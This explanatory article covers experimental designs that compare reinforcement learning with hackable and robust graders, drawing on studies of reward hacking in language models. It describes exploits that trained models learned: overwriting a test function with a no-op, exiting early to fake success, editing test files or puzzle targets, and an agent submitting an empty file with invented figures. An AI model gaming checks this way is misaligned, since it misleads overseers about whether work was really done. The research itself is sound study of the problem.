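# Controlled reinforcement learning runs with hackable and robust graders

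## What the experiment compares and why a control is needed

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to write from large amounts of text, often to improve them at tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. The score comes from a grader, which may be a set of unit tests, a program that compares answers, another AI model or a person. Graders make mistakes, and training can teach a model to produce outputs that its grader wrongly accepts, which researchers call reward hacking.

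To find out what a model learns from training with a hackable grader, researchers can train two copies of it, one with a grader it can cheat and one with a grader it cannot, and then give both the same tests. They mainly want to know whether a model that has learned to exploit one flaw becomes more likely to exploit flaws it has not encountered before.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

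In each training step, the model receives new task prompts and writes answers, called rollouts. Its choice of words is partly random, so repeated attempts at the same task differ. The grader gives each rollout a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward ones less probable. The model is never shown a correct solution, so training can only reinforce behavior it already produces sometimes, whether that is cheating or honest work.

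Many experiments on reward hacking use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. DeepSeek-AI used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 answers, or rollouts, to each question. GRPO subtracted the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divided the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Training then made rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, while a KL penalty kept the model close to a reference version of itself. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

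GRPO reinforces answers based only on their rewards. If a wrong answer earns more than the group average, the update makes it more likely, just as it would a right answer.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up the prices in a shopping basket and takes 10% off any total above £100. The grader runs the submitted code together with five tests, and awards 1 if the program finishes without an error and 0 otherwise. A correct function earns 1, but so does a file whose first line ends the program with the exit code for "success", because the tests never run and so can't produce an error.

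The proxy reward is the score the grader assigns, and it is the only score that affects training. The true reward reflects whether the task was really done. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between them the proxy gap. When both scores can only be 0 or 1, a reward hack is a rollout with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0, and the hack rate is the share of rollouts that are hacks. The grader can also make the opposite error and reject a correct function, which leaves a correct solution unrewarded but gives the model nothing to exploit.

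This definition depends only on the outcome, so a model that ends the program early by accident has still produced a reward hack, and training reinforces the accident. Wang and colleagues use the term more broadly, for a shift over the whole of training towards outputs that raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. Because the definition used here applies to single rollouts, researchers can count reward hacks and compare the counts between two models.

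The training score cannot reveal a hack by itself. If the grader accepts every correct answer, then

average proxy reward = share of tasks really done + hack rate

and a rising total may come from either part. An experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how far the parts can separate. The researchers ran GRPO for 20 rounds on a model that already produced many wrong answers that passed. The share of answers the grader accepted went from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, so wrong answers that passed grew from 39% of all answers to about 97%. All five repetitions moved the same way. Anyone watching only the proxy reward would have seen a nearly perfect model. The figures compare the model before and after GRPO, which is enough to show that the proxy and the truth came apart during training. It is not enough for questions about what the exploit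 did to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

### Why the untrained model is a poor yardstick

The matched experiment compares two sets of training runs, called arms. One arm uses a hackable grader, and the other uses a robust grader, which is the same grader with the known loopholes closed. Both arms use the same starting model, tasks, prompts, algorithm and amount of training. If the trained models' behavior differs more between the arms than between repeated runs within one arm, the researchers can attribute the difference to the grader.

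A cheaper design trains only the hackable arm and compares it with the model before training. The trouble with this is easy to write down. Let *U* be the hack rate of the untrained model on some new test, *R* the rate in the robust arm and *H* the rate in the hackable arm. Then

*H* − *U* = (*H* − *R*) + (*R* − *U*)

When a model is trained with a hackable grader, the change in its behavior combines the effect of the loophole with the effect of reinforcement learning on the same tasks with honest grading. Comparing the model only before and after this training measures the sum of the two effects. For instance, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in hackable coding environments, and its hack rate on a set of impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. To determine how much of that rise comes from the loophole, we also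 need the hack rate after equally long training with an honest grader.

*R* − *U* is not always close to zero, because reinforcement learning can change a model a good deal even when the reward carries no information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty graders, training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, against 29.1 points with correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced gains from random rewards in that model but found little or no benefit, and sometimes harm, in a Llama model. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before, and another is that a detail of the algorithm amplifies habits the model already has. Whatever the cause, a before-and-after comparison would include these gains in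 the grader's apparent effect, whereas a second arm trained for just as long would go through much the same change.

The prompts need matching for a similar reason. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. When an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the random tokens, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different with the random tokens alone. An experimenter who changed both the prompt's wording and the grader could easily mistake one effect for the other.

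Those results concern mathematical accuracy. Conduct can drift in either direction during training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct five times on coding problems with an exploitable grader and, as a control, five times in the same environment with every vulnerability patched. One of the loopholes was the early exit from the shopping-basket example. Learning to hack raised the models' score on a set of tests for harmful behaviour, while training in the patched environment lowered it. Comparing the hacking models only with the untrained model would therefore have understated the effect of the loophole.

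Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, found drift the other way. Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on office-like workflows with stated limits, such as a cap on calls to an outside service. Calls beyond the cap produced more genuine output, and the reward measured that output accurately. After training, the model did more real work but also broke the rules far more often. On one task, profitable violations reached 97.9%, although only a quarter of the training tasks offered a profitable violation. Whether this grader counts as robust depends on what the true reward includes. The grader is accurate if the task is only to produce output, but if the task includes staying within the cap, it wrongly rewards output from calls beyond the cap. Experimenters therefore have to define the task before calling a grader robust, and measuring output accurately does not guarantee that the control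 arm will behave well.

### A comparison without matched arms

Researchers can avoid the expense of training by testing models that developers have already released. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 of them as agents with a command line and a Python interpreter, on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data or searching logs. Every job had an honest solution but also allowed a shortcut. In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It read the script that would check its submission, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented performance figures.

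Two of the 13 models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, start from the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and differ in the training that followed. Thaman recorded exploits in 0.6% of DeepSeek-V3's evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and in 13.9% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's (10.0% to 18.5%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks. The rates for individual families warrant some caution. Each family has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would be about 1.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.4% to 0.8% given for DeepSeek-V3. The overall gap is far too wide to depend on this discrepancy. Thaman's count also includes runs that used an exploit and still got the task right, so it is broader than a hack rate in the sense used above.

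Thaman describes DeepSeek-V3 as a model whose later training centred on supervised finetuning (imitating example answers), and the related model DeepSeek-R1-Zero as the product of reinforcement learning alone. According to the developer's own documents, however, the pair is not a clean comparison between a model without reinforcement learning and a model with it.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
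|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Supervised finetuning | 1.5 million examples | none |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | GRPO |
| Tasks in reinforcement learning | coding, maths, writing, role-play, question answering | maths, coding, logic |
| Graders | fixed rules and learned reward models | fixed rules only |
| Exploit rate in Thaman's tests | 0.6% | 13.9% |

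DeepSeek-V3 also went through GRPO (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Some of its finetuning examples came from an internal version of DeepSeek-R1, so the supervised half of the comparison already includes output from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

Thaman's comparison also does not test a hackable grader against a robust one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the sibling that exploited more, had the grader that was, on paper, harder to cheat. DeepSeek-AI had seen models hack learned reward models, so it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with fixed rules instead, which the DeepSeek-V3 report describes as resistant to manipulation. Its coding tests may still have had flaws, but the comparison does not record whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero ever found one. The comparison also does not measure DeepSeek-V3-Base, so reinforcement learning may have taught DeepSeek-R1-Zero to exploit, or finetuning may have trained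 the habit out of the other sibling.

Thaman acknowledges much of this and calls the comparison observational. Other developers' models show a similar pattern, with higher exploit rates among those that rely most on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Thaman grants that differences in ability or training data could also produce this pattern. The result is a good reason to suspect the way these models were trained, but it cannot show that the grader in particular was the cause.

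### What a model might learn from a loophole

If the matched experiment goes to plan, the model in the hackable arm ends the program early on nearly every coding task, and the model in the robust arm never does. That difference alone is weak evidence of what the training taught, because at least three lessons would produce the same behaviour on the training tasks. They would lead to different behaviour only on a held-out loophole, one that was absent from training. An example is a task where ending the program early earns nothing, but someone has left the answer key in a readable file.

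If training in the hackable arm taught the model only one exploit, ending the program early, it should copy the answer key no more often than the model from the robust arm does. It might still try to end the program early even though that no longer works, which is a reason to count attempted hacks separately from successful ones.

The model may instead have learned a set of tricks, especially if the training tasks contained several loopholes. In that case, its hack rate should rise on new loopholes that it can exploit with one of those tricks or a close variant, such as a test script that it can silence instead of exit. Its hack rate on the answer key should stay at the robust arm's level.

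The lesson with the widest consequences would be a general tendency to look for whatever weakness the grader has and exploit it. If the model learned this, the hackable arm should have a higher hack rate even on loopholes that share no technique with the training tasks, as long as the model can find them. Wang and colleagues take this view when they treat individual hacks as instances of one general strategy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports results that fit this view, though it makes its comparison with the unmodified model.

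## Building a hackable grader and its robust twin

The matched experiment needs a grader that a model can cheat. The grader must produce false positives, meaning it accepts some answers that fail the task, and these must depend on something in the answer that the model can learn to produce.

### Which grading errors a model can exploit

Consider a grader that accepts one wrong answer in five and rejects one correct answer in five, purely at random. Correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so GRPO still pushes the model towards correct answers. In general, if the grader accepts a share *a* of the wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of the correct ones, a correct answer earns on average

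*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

more than a wrong one. Random errors shrink *J*, but as long as it stays above zero they mostly just slow learning down. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which leaves *J* at 0.2. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on a standard mathematics test still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. Not every model is so tolerant, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped.

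A grader's systematic errors depend on a property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. *Checking the Checkers* calls a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it. The model can't learn to cause random errors, because nothing in an answer predicts them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built errors of this kind into a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", another accepted any answer containing "python", and a control arm used the exact grader. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the model trained with the exact grader answered 85.6% of the sums correctly, compared with 64.3% for the "Certainly" grader and 0.6% for the "python" grader. The model in the "Certainly" arm opened with the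 word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. In the "python" arm, the model wrote something that looked like code and made up its output.

The trigger's frequency before training and its conditional advantage largely accounted for these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues define conditional advantage as how much better or worse than average the answers containing the trigger score under an exact grader. Common triggers led to collapse when they appeared with bad answers. When they appeared with good answers, training plateaued because nearly every answer soon earned full reward, leaving nothing to improve. Rare triggers that appeared with bad answers became even rarer and did no harm.

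A grader's overall error rate is a poor guide to how training with it will turn out. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct sum with one that accepted near misses on only one side. The one-sided grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it ended worse.

Models do not always learn to exploit a grader's systematic false positives. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 short Python exercises. One arm used the tests that come with the exercises, about three per exercise, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per exercise. Both arms had the same tasks, prompts, seeds and computing budget. The short test suites accepted many programs that the longer ones rejected, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But the share of these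 false positives did not grow over 400 training steps, and on held-out exercises the two arms of the main model finished only 0.20 points apart (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74).

This is likely because each false positive was specific to one exercise, where a wrong program happened to pass the tests. No single habit worked across exercises, so training had nothing general to reinforce. Zhang's claims cover only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find such a habit. But an experimenter who used these tests as the hackable grader would have had almost no hacking to study, even though the grader was faulty.

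### Four kinds of control

The most direct control is the same grader with its loophole closed. *Steering RL Training* (Wong et al., 2025) used this control for programming problems, where models could replace the function that tested their code. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) did the same with logic puzzles in which the model should state a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The hackable grader checked only whether the output classified the given trains correctly, and training with it taught models to list the answer for each train. The robust grader checked whether the output still worked on puzzles with the same logical structure, as a general rule would. Lists of answers failed this check, and the shortcut disappeared when models were trained with it.

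An oracle reward goes further and replaces the grader with the true reward, which requires a task whose true reward can be computed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses access control, where a program allows or blocks a request and the model must explain the decision. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so a computer can work out exactly which features of a request determined the decision. One of the paper's hackable graders checked only whether the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowers that score, and the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered.

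The grader gave the padded explanations a score of 0.940, but their true score had fallen from 0.731 before training to 0.667. The damage is therefore 0.064 relative to the score before training. The two runs trained on the oracle reward reached 0.838 and 0.905, so the damage relative to them is between 0.17 and 0.24.

That larger figure may include more than the exploit, because an oracle often gives the model information that the hackable grader would not provide even with its loophole closed. Another grader in the same experiment scored only the allow-or-block verdict, which the model already got right. In 137 of the 150 training steps, every rollout earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing, and its true score drifted to 0.714. This score is also far below the oracle arm's, but because the grader taught the model too little, not because the model cheated.

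Many tasks have no exact true reward. For these, researchers can use a stronger AI judge as the control. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, comparing training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge to training with GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger judge agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time, so models in the control arm may still find flaws to exploit. The option that takes the least compute is to use only the untrained model as the control, as Khursheed and colleagues did.

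| Control | Example | What a difference from the hackable arm contains |
|---|---|---|
| Same grader, loophole closed | Wong and colleagues | The effect of the loophole, if nothing else differs |
| Oracle reward | Arunkumar and colleagues | The effect of the loophole and of any extra information in the oracle reward |
| Stronger judge | *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | The effect of the weaker judge's additional errors; exploits that fool both judges cancel out |
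| Untrained model alone | Khursheed and colleagues | The effect of the loophole and of everything else that reinforcement learning changed |

### A test function that the model can replace

Wong and colleagues wanted hacking to arise on its own, so they ruled out prompts that tell the model to cheat and training on examples of cheating. A correct solution always had to earn full reward, so the model never had to choose between correctness and reward. The model had to almost never use the exploit before training, and it had to be small enough for other researchers to use. They chose Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode switched off, and medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode.

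The grader defines a function called run_tests(), which contains the test cases, then runs the model's code and calls run_tests(). In Python, later code can redefine a function, so if the model's answer includes its own run_tests(), the grader calls that version. A replacement that does nothing raises no error, and the grader treats the solution as correct. The prompt says only that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()", with no hint that the model can replace the function. Wong and colleagues consider this grader design a mistake that a researcher could easily make.

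They sorted each rollout by whether the code passed all the original tests, whether it defined its own test function, and whether it passed that function.

| Passes the original tests | Defines its own test function | Passes its own test function | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | – | Correct |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Correct, with an attempted hack |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reward hack |
| No | Yes | No | Failed attempt |
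| No | No | – | Incorrect |

The second row matters because a model may routinely overwrite the tests even when its solution is correct. Counting only successful hacks would miss this behavior, but if every overwrite counts as a hack, the total will include correct solutions.

Both arms trained for 200 GRPO steps on 992 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and three random seeds. A pass earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5. For the final test, Wong and colleagues used 113 other problems with the loophole open. The test function was always called run_tests() during training, but in the final test they drew its name from a list of ten similar names, such as evaluate_function or verify_answer, so that a model that had only memorised one name would fail to hack.

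Before training, 0.09% of the model's answers were hacks or attempted hacks. After training, the models from the hackable arm hacked in about 79% of answers, and the models from the robust arm in about 0%. In another 14% of answers, the hackable arm's models solved the problem but still supplied their own test function, so they tried to replace the tests in about 93% of answers overall. Some replacement functions returned immediately, some printed the results without checking them, and others tested only the simple examples from the problem statement or contained expected values altered to fit a wrong solution.

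The new function names show that the models had learned more than a fixed string. But the loophole is the same one as in training, so this is not a test of transfer.

The two arms also differed in their prompts, a difference that Wong and colleagues did not set out to study. The robust arm's prompt never mentioned an evaluation function, so those models had no training on the sentence that names it. Another condition kept both the loophole and the sentence, but deducted the full 3 points for a pass from every answer that met the study's definition of a hack. A hack then earned 0.5, the same as any other wrong answer in the correct format and the same as a robust grader would give it. The hack rate in those runs also ended at about 0%, so the difference in wording cannot explain the 79%.

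Runs with the penalty solved significantly more problems than runs in the robust arm, which surprised Wong and colleagues. They suggest that models in the robust arm may have been trying to tamper with tests in ways nobody was looking for, but they did not establish the cause.

Later versions of the work add loopholes that don't involve code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a medical chat environment in which part of the reward is for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers added that part deliberately, and the robust twin is the same reward without it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds biography writing, where the model can gain reward by inventing facts.

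### Countdown-Code and an exact true reward

The true reward for the LeetCode problems is also a set of tests, which a wrong program could in principle pass. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by using a task whose answers can be checked with simple arithmetic. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. For example, if the numbers are 2, 5 and 9 and the target is 47, the expression 5 × 9 + 2 works.

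The model receives the puzzle as two Python files and can change both. The file solution.py holds the numbers, the target and an empty place for the expression, and test.py checks the result. An honest model fills in the expression. A dishonest one can rewrite test.py so that it always returns True, or change the target in solution.py to 16 and submit 2 + 5 + 9. The two rewards are

*R*<sub>proxy</sub> = 1 if test.py returns True without an error, and 0 otherwise

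*R*<sub>true</sub> = 1 if the expression equals the original target and uses each original number exactly once, and 0 otherwise.

The true reward is exact because it is checked against the original puzzle, not the files the model has edited, and because an expression either meets both conditions or doesn't. It is also easy to compute, because a computer only has to evaluate one expression and check which numbers it contains, without hidden tests, a human reviewer or an AI judge. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with ordinary mathematics training, where the grader already compares the answer with the correct one and leaves almost no gap to exploit. They also contrast it with large software projects, which have many loopholes but where deciding whether the work was really done takes a lot of effort and is partly a matter of judgement.

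A robust twin is easy to build here, since the experimenter only has to train on *R*<sub>true</sub> instead of *R*<sub>proxy</sub>. Khalifa and colleagues did not run that arm and used the true reward only for measurement. The closest they came was training with a penalty that cut the reward for a hack from 1 to as little as 0.25. Their test of whether hacking carries over to other coding tasks also lacks a robust arm, because it compares the trained models with earlier versions of themselves.

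### Design errors and how they show in the data

A prompt can elicit the exploit without anyone noticing. Wong and colleagues tried two other loopholes in which the prompt showed the evaluation function and asked the model to include it in its answer. The models sometimes left the function out, and it was unclear whether they did so on purpose or copied the prompt carelessly. This problem shows up as a hack rate above zero in the untrained model and in the robust arm. Both rates were above zero for these two loopholes but close to zero with the original run_tests() prompt.

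Rewording the prompt is a further check. When Wong and colleagues explained that the function checks test cases and raises an error if one fails, the model still learned to hack, but at a rate of only about 21%. They ran this version only once, so the lower rate may be due to chance, or it may mean that misunderstanding contributed to the 79%.

Tests that contradict the task cause a different confusion. If the instructions ask for the sum of a list and a test expects the product, a model that edits the test may be cheating or correcting an obvious error. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, uses this conflict deliberately to measure cheating, because no honest solution can pass. In a training experiment, the same conflict makes the robust arm a poor control. No correct answer earns the reward for passing, so none of the answers accepted in the hackable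 arm are correct, and in the robust arm this reward stays at zero. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of rollouts with equal rewards, so the robust arm receives almost no training on those tasks, and comparing with it is little better than comparing with the untrained model. If only some of the tasks are contradictory, the pattern appears when results are broken down by task.

If the prompts differ between arms, the experimenter can check whether the wording matters before training by giving the untrained model both prompts and comparing its hack rate and accuracy. If the results differ, the wording has an effect of its own. Equal results are reassuring but not conclusive, because wording can also influence what the model learns, as the experiments with coin-toss rewards suggested. After training, it helps to test the models from both arms on both prompts. A gap between the models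 that appears under only one prompt points to the wording, or to a habit that a model has tied to the wording.

An undiscovered loophole in the robust grader is much harder to notice. In Countdown-Code, protecting test.py would not be enough. Khalifa and colleagues analysed the methods of two models that had learned to hack, and one never touched test.py and cheated only by changing the puzzle. If models in both arms learn the same unnoticed exploit, the gap between the arms shrinks, and the experimenter concludes that the loophole in the hackable grader had little effect.

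*Verifier Errors in RLVR* includes a proof that even the complete training record offers no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted answers. Detecting them requires a second measure that plays no part in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes such a check on a small AI model that graded mathematics answers and had done well on a fixed set of examples. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o regraded answers to 1,000 training questions. The small model's score and GPT-4o's moved together for about 450 iterations, then separated, and GPT-4o's dropped steeply towards the end. If the training reward in a supposedly robust arm diverges from an outside measure in this way, the arm isn't robust.

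Researchers can also look for loopholes before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, or running the grader on many varied inputs to find wrong answers that it accepts. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each grader ranked the worse of two above the better. The grader that rewarded padding ranked the worse explanation higher in 20.8% of pairs. The grader that scored only the verdict did so in 50.4%, no better than chance.

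Zhang drew 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and flagged those that passed the short tests but failed the long ones. The flags predicted well which exercises would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). This method can find only behavior that the untrained model already shows. At the 0.09% rate that Wong and colleagues measured, 16 samples for each of their 992 training problems would contain about 14 hacks or attempts among nearly 16,000 answers, which a researcher could easily overlook.

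Repairing a grader can introduce new errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit by Rajan in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by AI models were defective and rejected the reference solution. With such tests, the robust arm has a low training reward even though many of the rejected answers are correct. Systematic rejections can also teach the model strange habits. When Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected correct answers in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Checking a robust grader therefore requires reading some of the answers it rejects as well as some it accepts.

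In Zhang's experiment, the hardened grader ran long test suites instead of the original short tests, and for 313 of the 378 exercises in the full collection, the two suites had no tests in common. Zhang inspected all 2,821 answers from the main model's training that had earned a reward from the short tests but failed the long ones, and found that only 47.6% were wrong code.

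## Getting the model to find the loophole

A hackable grader and its robust version give different scores only to reward hacks. If the model never produces a hack during training, every rollout gets the same reward from both graders, and GRPO makes the same updates. Two runs with the same random seed would then produce the same model, and runs with different seeds would differ only by chance. Tests would show no gap between the arms, but researchers couldn't conclude anything about the effects of learning an exploit, because no model in either arm had learned one.

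A model may not find even a simple loophole during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with an AI judge and added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. They tried four features on each of two sets of tasks. In two of the eight combinations, the model never learned to collect the bonus, probably because the feature was too rare in answers to those tasks. In the other six, hacking began between step 68 and step 478. If training had stopped at step 200, three of those six would also have looked free of hacking.

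### How often a model stumbles on an exploit

If a model produces some behaviour in a share *p* of its rollouts, and a training step contains *N* independent rollouts, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in that step is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B replaced or tried to replace the test function in 0.09% of its answers before training. Each training step had 256 rollouts, so the chance of at least one attempt was 1 − 0.9991<sup>256</sup>, or about 21%, per step and about 90% over ten steps. A full run of 200 steps has 51,200 rollouts, which would be expected to include about 46 attempts even if the rate never rose. If a behaviour started at a rate of one in a million, the same run would have about a 5% chance of containing any examples of it.

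The 21% is slightly too high. The 0.09% includes failed attempts and attempts attached to correct solutions, and neither kind earns more reward than an honest answer would. The rollouts are also not fully independent, because they come in groups of 16 on the same problem. If attempts cluster on certain problems, fewer steps will contain one.

A model also needs many training steps to go from producing a hack once to producing it regularly. In these runs, the first attempts probably appeared within ten steps, but hacks took about 80 to 100 steps to outnumber correct solutions. For most of that time, training was amplifying a handful of rewarded examples.

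Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how many such examples a model needs. They define a loophole's exposure as the expected number of rewarded hacks per step:

exposure = *N* × *p* × *f*

where *f* is the share of these hacks that the grader accepts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using AI judges that sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The untrained model gave answers of this kind only 19 times in 174,760. Even with a judge that accepted all of them, exposure would have been below 0.03. To raise it, the researchers first finetuned the model on its own correct answers with some of these patterns mixed in. Three control runs without the patterns never learned to hack in 300 steps, while all three matching runs with them did.

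In all 12 runs of the main experiment that ended in hacking, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs. A further test compared two patterns. On 90% of problems, the judge accepted a bare claim that the answer could be proven, and on 61% it accepted a claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The model learned the "advanced algorithms" claim first because it already wrote that claim at least 3.6 times as often. No pattern in the main experiment took hold with an exposure below 1.92, and those that did take hold had each been rewarded between 234 and 804 times beforehand. These thresholds come from one small model and one set of training settings, but an experimenter can estimate exposure for any grader by sampling the untrained model and scoring the results.

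If one loophole is blocked, the model may find another. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the winning pattern blocked, a different pattern took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Closing the loophole that a trial run found is therefore not enough to make a grader robust.

Exposure does not measure whether the exploit tends to appear in good or bad answers, which also affected the outcome in Egashira and colleagues' experiment with trigger words. Wang, Hao and colleagues compared the odds of finding each bonus feature in successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. In the instruction-following tasks, the odds of finding the favoured words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and hacking began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and hacking began at step 478. Across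 the six combinations that produced hacking, a lower ratio generally went with a later start, though six is a small sample.

### Why failure on the task favours the hack

The effect of a rewarded hack depends on what the rest of its group earned, because GRPO updates the model according to each rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of 16 rollouts where a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, if one hack passes and 15 honest attempts fail, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, or about 0.24. The hack's advantage is then (15/16)/0.24, or about +3.9. If eight of the honest attempts also pass, the mean rises to 0.56 and the standard deviation to 0.50, and the hack's advantage falls to about +0.9. Each honest solution receives the same advantage, so the combined push towards honest solutions is eight times as large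 as the push towards the hack.

| Group of 16 rollouts | Advantages with the hackable grader | Advantages with the robust grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hack, 15 failures | Hack +3.9; each failure −0.3 | All 0 |
| 1 hack, 8 honest successes, 7 failures | Hack and each success +0.9; each failure −1.1 | Each success +1.0; hack and each failure −1.0 |
| 16 hacks | All 0 | All 0 |

(Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which changes 3.9 to 3.75.)

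With the robust grader, a group with no honest success gives no training signal, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems. Those same problems push the model most strongly towards the exploit when the grader is hackable. On problems that the model can sometimes solve, the robust grader trains it against any hack that appears.

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty with pairs of runs that differed only in their problems. The starting model solved 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. In 7 of the 12 pairs, the model learned to hack on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. An accepted hack had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also had different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

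A shortage of honest rewards also helps explain why hacking can fade and then return. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems. In the hackable arm, the models' code could overwrite the test function. Hacking developed in three phases:

- For about the first ten steps, many rollouts replaced the test function, but with genuine checks that the model's own solution then failed.
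- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped replacing the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After about step 25, they returned to replacing the tests, now with print statements that check nothing and so cannot fail. Hacks soon dominated.

Both models followed this course in all five repetitions. The early replacements look as much like a programmer's habit of supplying tests as like cheating, which is a reason not to infer intent from attempted hacks. In these runs, the models were already replacing the tests, so they only had to find a version of the replacement that earned reward.

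Wu and Tang then varied how much reward the models could earn honestly. Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving easy and medium problems honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer, still returned to it. In another test, Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase before hacking took over in both models. This is good evidence that learning from honest solutions holds hacking back. Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing output looks like, but they did not test this separately.

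The robust arm had no write access to the tests during training. When both arms had write access after training, Phi models from the hackable arm hacked in 99.9% of their answers, and those from the robust arm in 2.5%. For Llama, the rates were 78.9% and 1.9%.

An experimenter who wants hacking to emerge should choose problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, so that the arm with the robust grader still receives some training.

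### Models that do not find the exploit

A model may not learn to exploit a loophole even when it is in plain view. In Countdown-Code, the model can edit both the puzzle and the file that checks it. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in this environment with GRPO, using 8 rollouts per puzzle. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six improved at the real task despite the faulty grader.

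Khalifa and colleagues then unintentionally trained the resistant models on some examples of hacking. To prepare models for reinforcement learning, they had collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, and about 1.2% of the passing solutions, or fewer than 200, were hacks. After finetuning on this collection, the models still hacked at a rate close to zero. But hacking emerged within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with hacking rates above 96%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

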